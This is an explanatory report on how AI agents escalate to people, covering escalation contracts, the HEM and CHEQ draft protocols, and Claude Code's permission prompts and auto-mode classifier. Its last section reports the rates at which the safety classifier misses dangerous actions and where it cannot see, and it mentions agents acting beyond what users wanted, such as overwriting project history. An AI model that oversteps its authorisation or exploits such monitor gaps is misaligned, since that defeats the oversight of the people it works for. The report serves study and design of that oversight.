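# Escalation contracts for AI agents: when an agent stops, who takes over and how work continues

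## What an escalation contract specifies

An escalation contract specifies in writing what happens when an autonomous AI agent has to stop and involve a person. Its designers settle the terms before the agent runs. The contract has six parts: the condition that makes the agent stop, the information the agent passes on, the saved state of the work, the person who takes responsibility, the action that person must take, and what happens to the work afterwards. In an escalation, the agent stops some or all of its work and passes a decision, or the whole task, to a person or a more capable agent.

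### Agents and half-finished work

An AI agent is a language model that, in the software developer Simon Willison's words, "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model requests an action, such as a database query. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to pick its next action. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that files the receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, categorises the expense and submits it through the company's system. Then the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't have the figure for the cap, so it might pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive.

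Suppose the agent pauses after the hotel charge fails, with some receipts already in the expense system and the rest waiting. If the user closes the window, the claim is left partly filed, and a colleague who starts again from the first receipt may file several receipts twice. A user can close a chatbot halfway through a response without this problem, because the chatbot has produced only text.

A side effect is a change an agent makes outside its own memory, such as a payment, an email or a deleted file. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, that a language model becomes an agent when surrounding systems let its outputs change external state. When an agent stops, some side effects have happened and others are pending. A few may be uncertain, for instance when the agent has sent a payment order and the bank has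 not yet confirmed it.

Most side effects can be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call separately, without access to the customers' wider systems. The 0.8% is also an average, so it offers little reassurance to a company whose agent mainly sends money.

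### Six questions about one invoice

In an invented example, an agent pays a company's supplier invoices and may pay at most €10,000 on its own. It reaches invoice INV-42, for €18,400, and finds that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday. The supplier may have moved to another bank, or a fraudster may be trying to divert the money. Each of the six parts of the contract raises a question about INV-42 that a complete contract for this agent would have to settle in advance.

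The trigger is the condition that makes the agent stop and escalate. It should make clear whether the agent stops because of the amount, the new bank details or either one, and so whether an invoice for €9,000 with the same new account number would go through. It should also establish whether the agent stops before drafting the transfer or only before submitting it. Without a trigger, stopping depends on the model's judgement at the time, and the agent may pay without escalating. A late trigger is also a problem. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that human help was much less effective at restoring service quality once the customer's mood had worsened. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative, before the algorithm escalated, could resolve the problem and partly repair the mood. Those workers chose which chats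 to enter, so some of the difference may be due to the chats they chose.

Next comes the context packet, the structured information that goes to whoever must decide or take over. Does that person get the agent's whole log, or one page with the old and new account numbers, the name of whoever changed them and the agent's limit? Without a packet, the person has to reconstruct the case or approve it blind. Agents write uneven packets when left to themselves. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) rated the tickets that coding agents wrote when they met a barrier that would not go away. A useful ticket had to give four things:

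- the blocker;
- the agent's progress;
- the request for help;
- the resume condition, meaning an observable sign that work can continue.

The study rated 74.1% of the tickets sufficient and the other 25.9% partly sufficient. Agents that escalated often did not always write sufficient tickets. Kimi K2.5 escalated in 82.0% of these runs, but only 52.7% of its tickets were sufficient. Qwen 30B escalated in 19.7% of runs, and 86.9% of its tickets were sufficient.

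A checkpoint is a saved copy of the workflow's state from which work can continue later. If the answer about INV-42 takes until Monday, the process that was running the agent may have ended by then. Without a checkpoint, the agent would start again from the beginning and could pay the invoice twice. The contract should specify what the checkpoint contains, such as the invoice, the checks already made and the reference number of any transfer already drafted. A double payment is still possible with a checkpoint, because it only records what was true when the agent stopped. It won't show, for example, that somebody in accounts paid the invoice by hand over the weekend.

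The owner of an escalation is the named person or role that has accepted responsibility for the matter and has authority to decide it. An escalation can fail unnoticed when it has no such owner. A message to a shared inbox may reach ten people without any of them owning the matter, and a clerk may accept it but lack authority over a payment of €18,400. For INV-42, the contract should specify whether the owner is the clerk, the finance manager or the buyer who knows the supplier, and whether the employee who entered the new bank details may also approve the payment. It also needs a timeout rule for when nobody answers within the set time. If the invoice falls due on Friday and the owner is on leave, this rule determines whether the system asks someone else, holds the payment or sends it. Without a written rule, the outcome depends on how the software happens to behave.

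The intervention is the specific action asked of the owner, such as approving, changing, redirecting or ending the work. "Please look at INV-42" is too vague because it leaves unclear whether the owner should approve the amount, verify the account or both. It also leaves unclear whether verifying means phoning the supplier and, if the contact details changed along with the account, which number to call. An owner who clicks "approve" because €18,400 matches the purchase order has not checked where the money is going. Zhu and Cai describe several ways approval goes wrong: prompts come too often, are too technical or arrive after the meaningful decision, and people rubber-stamp a recommendation that the agent framed confidently.

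That leaves the outcome, of which there are three.

- Resume: the agent continues from the reached state after the intervention.
- Unwind: the agent or a person reverses the completed steps, or compensates for them, before the work ends or restarts. Compensation is needed because nobody can unsend an email, though somebody can send a correction.
- Terminate: the run ends for good and the agent loses its authority to act on the task.

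An escalation contract specifies what happens after each outcome. If the owner confirms the new account, the contract states whether the agent pays at once or checks the details again first. If the owner suspects fraud, it states who cancels a transfer that the agent has already drafted. If the finance manager pays INV-42 by hand, it states what prevents the agent from paying it again on its next run. Without such terms, a "no" from the owner is ambiguous, and the agent may halt with a transfer still pending or look for another way to get the invoice paid. Zhu and Cai distinguish the persistence of a task from the persistence of credentials. Closing a task does not by itself revoke the agent's credentials, so the contract needs a separate step for revoking them.

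### Approval requests, handoffs and emergency stops

People use "human in the loop" for several arrangements that require different things of the contract. In an approval request, the agent asks about one action and keeps the task. For example, the owner approves or rejects the €18,400 transfer, and the agent goes on to the next invoice. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) calls the version that pauses before every potentially consequential action pre-execution approval. It distinguishes this from post-execution review, in which the agent acts and a person inspects the result before the agent commits it or continues. In a third pattern, the agent runs on its own until it meets a risk signal, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. INV-42 fits the third pattern best, since the owner is unlikely to want to approve every small bill, such as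 €40 for stationery.

A handoff moves the task itself from one agent or person to another. If the company's fraud team takes over INV-42, the agent has to leave the invoice alone from then on. During the handoff, there is a risk that both act on the task or that neither does. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for workspaces that people and agents share, addresses this risk by having the coordinating software reassign tasks only after one participant proposes the handoff and another accepts it. CHAP treats two lighter exchanges separately. An agent can ask a quick question with a default answer that applies if nobody replies in time. It can also decline to answer on stated grounds, such as insufficient evidence or a limit on its authority, which opens an escalation.

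Deployed products do less at this point. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looked at three that pass customer conversations from an AI agent to a human representative. Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce send the conversation history, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. The study found that all three support continuity, but it found no evidence that the representative had understood the case.

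In an emergency stop, somebody outside the agent, rather than the agent itself, halts it immediately, without waiting for a convenient point. For example, a finance manager who discovers that the agent has been paying into changed accounts all morning would stop it without waiting for a context packet. Because the halt is immediate, it may interrupt a batch of payments with no fresh checkpoint. Somebody still has to find out afterwards which side effects happened, take ownership and choose an outcome, and the contract can specify in advance who that is.

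Most interruptions are milder. In a sample of 500,000 human interruptions of its coding agent, Anthropic found that people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. People in both groups were redirecting the agent and intended to keep using it.

### A specification without a standard

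This report uses "contract" in the engineering sense, meaning a specification of what each side of an interface must provide and may expect. Zhou and colleagues use the word the same way when they describe communication protocols as machine-readable contracts. An escalation contract is not a legal agreement, so whether the company owes its supplier interest on a late payment depends on other documents.

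There is no agreed standard for writing an escalation contract. Zhu and Cai, who covered the literature up to 31 August 2026, call agent-to-human delegation "an escalation pattern, not a settled protocol", though they find parts of one in existing standards. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects models to tools, lets a tool's server ask the user for structured input, which the user can accept, reject or cancel. Agent2Agent, a protocol for exchanging tasks between agents, has an "input-required" state in which a task waits for more information and then continues under the same identifiers. Both features handle sending a question and returning the answer, but whoever deploys the agent must decide which employee may answer and what happens to the work already done. The Human Escalation Mechanism, a proposed internet protocol, is intended to be more general.

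Standards bodies have begun work on related topics. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on AI agents. It covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST gives the risk of a fragmented ecosystem as one reason for the initiative. The law firm Pillsbury reported that a US request for information, with comments due on 9 March 2026, asked about escalation protocols and other oversight controls. Draft international guidance on human oversight of AI systems, listed in DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), was open for public comment until 16 February 2026.

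In the meantime, engineers write their own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a textbook on building agents, gives one of the more explicit versions. Its minimal "escalation handoff package" has five items: the original task, word for word; a summary of what the agent has done, tried and failed at; the reason for escalating, with evidence; the full state of the agent's loop, saved so that work can continue from the same point; and the agent's suggested next steps, labelled as a suggestion. The package covers some of the six parts well and others not at all.

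| Part of the contract | Nearest item in Roitman's package | Still open for INV-42 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Escalation reason | Whether a spending limit counts as a reason |
| Context packet | Task statement, progress summary, escalation reason | Which side effects are done, pending or unconfirmed |
| Checkpoint | Resumption context | What changed outside the agent while it waited |
| Ownership | None | Who decides, with what authority, by when |
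| Intervention | Suggested next steps | What the owner must actually do |
| Outcome | Resumption only | When to unwind or terminate, and how |

The trigger is harder to classify than the table suggests. Roitman gives three reasons to escalate: the agent is making no progress, it is unsure that its course is right, or the task needs a capability it lacks. One rule he proposes is to estimate the probability of success from the history so far and escalate when it falls below a threshold, *P*(success | history) < *p*<sub>min</sub>. He suggests a threshold of 0.9 for a medical agent and 0.5 for one that summarises content. These reasons don't cover an agent that is 99% sure INV-42 is genuine and is able to pay it, but doesn't have permission to. Roitman does call for human approval of financial transactions as a security control in a separate chapter, but nothing in the handoff package connects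 that control to the escalation trigger.

The larger gap is ownership, because the package goes to "the human or higher-level orchestrator" and no item records who that is or whether they have accepted it. Roitman's running example, a glucose-monitoring system, is more specific than his list. It sends a doubtful recommendation to a caregiver agent, which can pass it on to a human clinician. The four-part ticket in *Knowing When to Stop* improves on the package by including a specific request and a condition for resuming, but it doesn't specify an owner either.

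Both lists also assume that the work will continue. If the owner of INV-42 decides that the new bank details are fraudulent, the saved loop state is of little use, because nobody wants the agent to continue from there. Roitman separately lists conditions for ending a loop, including a step limit, an exhausted budget and a fatal error. Those conditions stop the agent, but a transfer it has already drafted stays in the bank's queue until somebody cancels it.

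## A proposed internet protocol for escalation to humans

The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) is a proposed protocol for pausing an AI agent until a person decides what should happen next. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) specifies the states, messages, decisions and deadlines that the software would have to follow. HEM fills two of the gaps in Roitman's handoff package by naming the people who may decide and setting rules for when none of them answers.

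The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not adopted it. Tom Sato of MyAuberge K.K., a company in Nagano, Japan, is the only author. The first version is dated 10 May 2026. The eighth, numbered 07, is dated 5 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027.

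That pace has led to errors in the text. In version 05, of 30 June, Sato added ten new kinds of interaction with the person who decides. But according to notes in version 07, version 05 had only placeholders for several core sections, which covered the escalation request, the six decisions, the ban on changes during a pending decision and the timeout rules. Anyone who built software from version 05 alone would have had no deadlines to implement. Version 06 restored the sections from version 04. Some repairs are unfinished, and whether to restore an older passage about the people who make the decisions is marked as "Tom's call" in one note.

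### What stops the agent

In HEM, the agent is stopped by separate software, the controller, which sits between the agent and whatever it acts on. Before each change, the agent sends the controller a request with its goal, its confidence and the intended action. The controller checks the request against rules written in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, and makes the change only if the rules permit it. Each change concerns a "governed object", such as a hotel booking or invoice INV-42, the €18,400 bill whose supplier had new bank details.

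A session begins as inactive, and the controller handles the agent's requests normally. When a trigger fires, the session becomes pending and the controller contacts a person. A valid decision moves the session to resolved, and it then returns to inactive. If the person's time runs out, the session enters a timeout state and the controller applies a rule the operator chose in advance. The session enters the fifth state, chain exhausted, when everyone on the list has run out of time. The draft's list of permitted moves between states omits the move from timeout back to pending, which the controller needs to try the next person.

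Ten classes of trigger can make a session pending.

| Group | Classes | The controller stops the session when |
|---|---|---|
| Rules set in advance | 1 and 3 | a policy sends the action to a person (1), or a monitored value or event reaches a declared threshold (3) |
| The agent's own request | 2 | the agent marks human involvement as required |
| Doubt about the mission or the law | 4 and 5 | the wider mission has been suspended, failed or abandoned (4), or the laws of two jurisdictions conflict (5) |
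| Observed wrongdoing | 6 and 7 | the session turns up evidence of an absolutely prohibited harm (6) or of a legal violation (7) |
| Resources | 8, 9 and 10 | the estimated cost exceeds the budget (8), use passes a warning level (9), or the budget runs out (10) |

HEM's class 2 covers the stuck or unsure agent that Roitman had in mind, if the agent asks for help. The other classes can stop an agent that is confident and capable. A class 1 policy could refer every payment over €10,000 to a person. Changed bank details could trigger a class 3 threshold, which would stop the session even if the agent had noticed nothing wrong.

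For classes 6 to 10, the controller must not wait for the agent to declare uncertainty. When one of the controller's own rules stops an agent that had declared none, the controller logs the mismatch. An operator could use these entries to find situations where the agent is overconfident. For class 7, the controller must grade evidence of law-breaking as suspicious, probable or evident, but Sato lists the grading method as an open issue.

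Actions in medicine, aviation and nuclear operations require a person's approval however the operator configures the system. In one of the draft's examples, an agent is about to advance a patient's chemotherapy cycle. The policy permits the step, but the controller halts it and sends the request to the patient's oncologist, who reviews the laboratory results and approves the step within a set time.

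### What the person receives

The escalation request is HEM's context packet. The controller builds it as a structured, digitally signed message, and its main fields are:

- identifiers for the escalation, the session, the object and the agent's authorisation;
- the class of trigger and its details, with a reference to the reason for the policy if a policy caused the stop;
- the agent's goal, its stated confidence and the action it requested;
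- the object's current state and the actions open to the agent if the person approves;
- the people who may decide, in order, and the time each of them has;
- a score for how far the operator has come to trust the agent, with its recent trend.

A finance manager could learn from this that the agent wanted to pay INV-42 and which rule stopped it. No required field lists the steps the agent has already completed or the side effects that are still unconfirmed. There is also no dedicated field for the details of the action, such as the amount and the account number. An implementer could put these in the trigger details or in an optional field for extra data, but one system that follows HEM might show the manager the new account number while another might not.

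Sato pays more attention to the wording of the choice. If the person has several options, the controller must offer between two and five, in random or alphabetical order, and describe the consequence of each in neutral language. It may write "This action will delete the booking record" but may not add "unfortunately". These rules make rubber-stamping less likely but don't prevent it, since the controller may still mark one option as recommended. The agent also writes its own goal description, which could slant the decision. The controller must log that description before sending the request so an auditor can examine it later.

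### Waiting for the decision

While a session is pending, the controller rejects all requests to change the object, even those the policy would otherwise allow. The agent may read the object's state and the log, and plan its next steps. If another trigger fires for the same object, the controller adds the new information to the existing request and resends it, so the person doesn't receive two competing questions about one invoice.

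The ban applies to a whole session, even though separate objects can have separate escalations, so how much work stops depends on how the company sets up its sessions. A company that opened a new session for each invoice could go on paying INV-43 while INV-42 waited. If one session handled the whole batch, one doubtful invoice would hold up the rest. An attacker could also use the ban to freeze work by causing repeated escalations, so the controller has to limit how often a single session can escalate.

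HEM has no rule for an action that is already under way when the trigger fires. Suppose the agent submits a payment, and a second later the changed bank details trigger a class 3 threshold. The controller will reject the next request, but the bank already has the first one. The draft requires the log to show no change to the object between the trigger and the end of the escalation, so it's unclear how the controller should record a payment that completes during that time. When a person's approval expires after a set time, the draft allows an action that began before the expiry to finish, but it has no equivalent provision for the ban on changes.

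The protocol also doesn't cover the agent's working memory. The controller keeps the state of the object and a log, but it doesn't save the agent's conversation, partial results or plan. Software such as LangGraph can store and reload these. If the agent's process ended while it was waiting for approval, no agent would be running to continue the work when the approval arrived, and the operator would have to use the log to reconstruct where the agent had stopped.

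HEM's closest equivalent to a checkpoint is the "natural breakpoint", a place where the agent could usefully stop. When resources run short, the request lists these breakpoints and the resources needed to reach each one. In the draft's example, a user asks an agent to research a subject, write a report and email it to clients. The whole job needs 95,000 tokens, the units of text by which AI providers measure use, but the agent has only 45,000 left. It can finish the research with 40,000 but would need 60,000 to complete the report. The person can accept the research alone, buy more capacity or wait seven hours for the budget to reset. This presents the choice helpfully, but a breakpoint only marks a place to stop, so the agent's state still has to be saved by other means.

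### Six decisions

HEM gives the person six possible decisions, each with a fixed effect.

- Approve: the controller checks the policy again and carries out the action if the policy permits it.
- Approve with constraints: the controller adds the person's conditions to the policy check. The conditions can have an expiry time.
- Redirect: the controller blocks the original action and checks a different one that the person has chosen. If the policy forbids that too, the person can decide again within the same escalation.
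- Terminate: the controller revokes the agent's authorisation and closes the session.
- Defer: the controller extends the deadline, and the session stays pending.
- Approve with payment: the controller verifies the payment reference, adds to the agent's budget and lets the work continue. This decision is valid only for the resource triggers, classes 8 to 10.

The draft protocol has no general way to refuse one action and let the agent continue its other work. It includes a "deny" decision for questions the controller asks before certain actions, but a note in the draft marks that decision's status as unconfirmed. For other escalations, an owner who wanted the agent to skip INV-42 would have to redirect it to a permitted action, such as putting the invoice on hold, or terminate the session.

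Approval never overrides policy. Suppose the company forbids payments to accounts less than two days old. The finance manager approves INV-42, the controller checks the policy again, and the payment fails because the supplier's details changed yesterday. Sato separates the two because the person judges whether an action is appropriate in the circumstances, while the policy determines whether anyone may take it. This protects the company when a manager approves in haste or under pressure from a fraudster.

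It also means that if the policy forbids the agent to pay more than €10,000, no approval will get INV-42 paid. The policy has to send larger payments to a person instead. Even then, the controller responds to the person's approval by running the same policy again, and the draft doesn't explain why the result would be different the second time. An implementer could solve this by adding the approval to the policy's inputs.

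The instructions for resuming contain a more dangerous ambiguity about who carries out an approved action. The rule for approvals assigns this to the controller, but a later passage allows the agent to carry out its original action once the person has approved it. Software that followed both could pay INV-42 twice.

Each decision needs the person's digital signature, and the controller accepts only one decision per escalation, so nobody can reuse an old approval. But the signature covers only the escalation's number, the person's identity, the type of decision and the time. The controller's signature on the request ties the approval to an action. Neither signature covers the conditions in an approval with constraints, or the new action in a redirect. As the draft stands, someone who could alter the message on its way to the controller could change "pay, but only to the old account" to "pay"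 without invalidating the signature. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), another single-author Internet-Draft, is stricter. It has the approver sign a record that includes a fingerprint of the exact action, a single-use code and a validity period.

Termination has a fixed order:

1. The controller records the decision and who made it, and revokes the agent's authorisation with every system that relies on it.
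2. If this was the only active session under a wider mission, the controller starts revoking that mission too.
3. The controller applies the ending that the operator defined for the object in its current state, and marks the session as terminated.

The controller must complete the revocation in step 1 and begin any revocation in step 2 before it confirms the decision to anyone. This provides the separate revocation step a contract needs, but only for authority the agent holds through HEM. A bank password the agent obtained separately would remain valid.

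Any undoing of the agent's work happens in step 3, and HEM leaves the operator to decide what to undo. If the agent has already drafted the transfer for INV-42, the draft is cancelled only if the company has written a rule in advance that cancels drafted transfers when a session ends. The person terminating the session must also give a written reason that includes a "safety basis". The controller checks only that this field isn't empty. A manager who ends the session because a colleague has already paid the invoice by hand would have to invent a safety concern or write something irrelevant.

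### Deadlines and the chain of people

The operator lists the people who may decide, in a fixed order, and Sato calls this list the designation chain. Each person has a time limit of at least 60 seconds, and the draft sets no maximum. The clock starts when the controller delivers the request or records an attempt to deliver it. If delivery fails, the controller goes straight to the next person. If the time runs out, the controller must notify the next person within 30 seconds.

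Each person may defer once per escalation, by no more than their original time limit. The longest wait for a chain of *n* people with time limits *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>n</sub> is therefore about 2(*t*<sub>1</sub> + … + *t*<sub>n</sub>), plus up to 30 seconds for each move to the next person. For example, if three people have 15 minutes each, and all of them defer for the maximum and then let the extra time run out, the agent waits about 90 minutes. If none of them responds at all, the chain runs out after about 45 minutes.

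A rule about reminders can shorten these waits. By default, the controller prompts a person after five minutes without activity. It may send three prompts, and if the third goes unanswered, it must treat the person's time as over. Someone who deferred in the first minute and then went quiet would get prompts at about minutes 6, 11 and 16, and would lose the turn well before minute 30. The rule cuts longer limits by even more. A company might give its finance director four hours to answer, but if the director is in a meeting, the controller could move on after 15 or 20 minutes. The company can prevent this by lengthening the interval between prompts, if it notices that the two settings interact.

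The operator must also choose in advance what happens when one person's time runs out. The controller can move to the next person, suspend the object, terminate the session or approve the action automatically. Automatic approval has several limits:

- The controller has to check the policy first, and must suspend the object if the policy forbids the action.
- It is unavailable for any type of change that the operator has classed as high-value.
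- It is unavailable when a policy sent the action to a person in the first place.

If the company had used a class 1 policy to catch INV-42, silence could never count as consent to the payment.

Once the whole chain has run out, the only options are suspension, which is the default, and termination. Suspension is a cautious choice for a payment, since a late invoice usually costs less than a fraudulent transfer. It would suit other work less well, such as moving patients' appointments, if the agent was halfway through. A suspended object stays suspended until someone releases it by hand through a "governance recovery process", but the draft doesn't describe that process or specify who runs it. It's also unclear whether a manager who replies on Monday can still approve. In one passage a suspended session remains pending and could presumably accept a decision, while in another the controller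 must reject any decision that arrives after the chain has run out.

The chain improves on a shared inbox because it names particular people and gives each of them authority. But it doesn't establish that any of them has accepted responsibility, which hospitals treat as an essential step in handovers. The controller waits for confirmation that the message arrived, which a phone can send while its owner is asleep. Sato leaves these people's duties, including what their silence means, to a later document.

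### Detecting tired approvers

HEM also has a rule to stop people from approving requests without reading them. Before accepting an approval, the controller calculates a "human readiness score" between 0 and 1, a weighted average of five components.

| Component | Default weight | Scores 0 when |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.25 | the person decides in under 3 seconds |
| Variety of decisions | 0.20 | the last ten decisions are identical |
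| Written reasons | 0.20 | the person gives none where HEM recommends them |
| Length of session | 0.20 | the session exceeds the operator's maximum |
| Emotional signals | 0.15 | response times vary widely, written reasons sound negative and the person reports being upset |

The fatigue rule applies when the score falls below 0.40 and the person has also become more than 60% faster over the last five approvals, made three approvals in a row in under 10 seconds each, or given written reasons for fewer than 10% of approvals where HEM recommends them. The controller then tells the person that it has detected fatigue and refuses further approvals from them for 30 minutes, a period operators can set anywhere from 10 minutes to 24 hours. Afterwards, the controller must show the waiting requests again before it accepts any new approval.

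In Sato's example, a purchasing agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes. By the 40th approval, the person's decision time has dropped from 45 seconds to under 3, and the controller imposes the rest period. The formula doesn't guarantee that result. The person would score 0 for response time and, after ten identical approvals, 0 for variety. If the session is still short and there are no emotional signals, session length and emotional signals contribute their full 0.20 and 0.15, so the total is 0.35 + 0.20*r*, where *r* is the score for written reasons. HEM recommends reasons for approvals with constraints but makes them optional for plain approvals, so somebody who only clicks "approve" may not have skipped any recommended reasons. If the controller counts that as a perfect record, *r* is 1, the total is 0.55 and the rule doesn't apply.

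An exception weakens the rule further. An attacker could flood a person with trivial requests to trigger the rest period and block important approvals. To prevent this, the controller raises an alert instead of imposing a rest if more than 40% of the requests behind the low score came from one agent session in the last 15 minutes. But a person who supervises a single busy agent gets all their requests from one session, so the exception would probably also apply to the purchasing example and to a finance manager with one invoice agent.

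Users of coding agents approve most of the prompts they see, so the problem is real, but the draft contains no data to support its thresholds of 0.40, 60% and 10 seconds. Its privacy and logging rules also conflict. The controller must delete each person's readiness data at the end of the day unless that person consents to longer storage, yet it must also write the score into a permanent log that operators should keep for at least 14 months.

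### No test results so far

Sato mentions a reference implementation but reports no test results, deployments or independent implementations. Nobody has measured whether the escalation request leads to better decisions, or how often the fatigue rule would interrupt an attentive person. An independent team would also have a lot to build, because HEM depends on seven companion drafts, also by Sato, which cover matters such as how the agent declares its intentions and how the system keeps audit records.

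The central claim, that an agent cannot opt out of HEM, also needs qualifying, because it holds only if every route to the outside world passes through the controller. The draft sets three levels of conformance for preventing anyone from suppressing an escalation. Hardware enforces this at the highest level, but the protection at the lowest is only "probabilistic", so a company could run a conforming system that does not guarantee escalation.

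### CHEQ: confirmation at the service

*CHEQ*, or "Confirmation with Human in the Loop Exchange of Quotations" (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), proposes a narrower protocol in which a person accepts or rejects one action at a time. It is also an individual Internet-Draft, and it expired in April 2026 without being revised.

In the proposal's example, an agent tries to book a flight. It sends the booking to the airline's server, which recognises that the request comes from an agent and finds that its policy requires confirmation, perhaps because the fare is over $100. The server holds the booking and returns a set of web addresses. One of them takes the user's browser to a confirmation server, which asks the user to log in and displays the flight, the date and the price. These details come from the airline, so the language model cannot misstate them. If the user accepts, the confirmation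 server signs the details and returns them to the airline, which completes the booking. The agent checks back for the result.

Under the CHEQ draft, the service that the agent calls, such as an airline or bank, decides when a person must confirm, following a policy set by the user or the provider. This contradicts Sato, who describes CHEQ as letting the agent choose whether to ask and treats that as its main difference from HEM. Both protocols take the decision away from the agent, but the agent's operator enforces the stop in HEM, while the service does so in CHEQ.

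For INV-42, CHEQ would have one clear advantage over HEM: the bank would show the finance manager the account number it was about to pay, which HEM's request might leave out. The bank could also collect the account details directly from the manager, so that the agent never saw them. But the bank recognises agents from clues such as the network address or the type of account, and the protection would fail if it didn't recognise the caller as one. CHEQ also has no chain of deciders, no timeout rule and no way to redirect the agent, and Rosenberg and colleagues left the detailed specification "to be filled in". CHEQ could serve as the confirmation step within an escalation contract, as HEM allows, but the rest of the contract would have to come from elsewhere.

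### HEM and Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Sato presents HEM as "the technical specification for human oversight required by EU AI Act Article 14", but elsewhere in the draft disclaims any promise that a conforming system satisfies the law. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and lists what those people must be able to do. It doesn't require any particular protocol. An agent that pays supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

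The article does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets its start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I. Most systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

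Several of the draft's references to Article 14 are wrong. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 3 has only points (a) and (b), but Sato cites a point (d) as the source of mandatory review in certain fields and a point (e) in connection with the written reasons for termination. The draft also lists automatic logging as an Article 14 requirement, though the article doesn't mention logging. A company would have to correct these references before using them in its compliance documents.

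HEM goes further than the law on over-reliance. Article 14 requires that people be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. The draft's claim that it requires the system to prevent over-reliance is incorrect. A notice explaining the signs of fatigue would help with awareness, but a 30-minute block on approvals would be an extra measure that the company chooses to take.

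The claim is weakest on stopping the system. Article 14 requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Sato equates this with the pending state and the ban on changes. But only the controller can make a session pending, and a person can terminate it only in reply to an escalation. None of the ten trigger classes covers a finance manager who sees the agent paying into changed accounts and wants to stop it at once. The company could add a trigger for this, which HEM allows, or suspend the agent's wider mission, which sets off a class 4 trigger. It would still have to decide what happens to payments already under way, since a ban on new requests doesn't recall a transfer from the bank.

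## When Claude Code stops to ask

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files, runs commands and uses the network on a developer's behalf. Unlike Sato, Anthropic has measured how carefully people read Claude Code's approval requests and how often an automated check misses a dangerous action.

### Permission prompts

In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit a file, run a command or reach the network, and shows the user the proposed action to approve or refuse. Users can also set rules in advance. An allow rule lets matching commands run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command in every mode.

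Users approve nearly all of these prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates alone don't show that users had stopped reading the prompts. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval before starting work, so they were willing to object to some requests.

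To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people might be more careful with their own files, but that doesn't explain the drop during a session. HEM's fatigue rule is meant to catch this kind of decline.

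Many users had already turned off the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, often one broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

### Auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in late March 2026. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, replaces the user in reviewing riskier actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services. Most actions skip the classifier because Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review.

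The review has two stages. A fast filter allows or blocks each action, and blocks when in doubt. If it blocks, the classifier looks at the same action again and reasons through it before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But the second stage also increased the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17% of a set of real ones.

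| Test | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed the action | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Allowed the action | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | Allowed the action | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic improved the classifier | Allowed the action | 7% |

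The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not authorised the agent to overwrite the project's history. An invoice agent's classifier could make the same mistake by treating "pay this week's invoices" as consent to pay into a new bank account.

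The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and hostile text on a web page can't reach it directly. For INV-42, this design would also hide the most important fact, that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday. That fact is in a tool result, so the classifier would receive only a payment to an account number. Claude Code lets operators attach a note to a tool result for the classifier to read, but they would have to think to add one for changed bank details.

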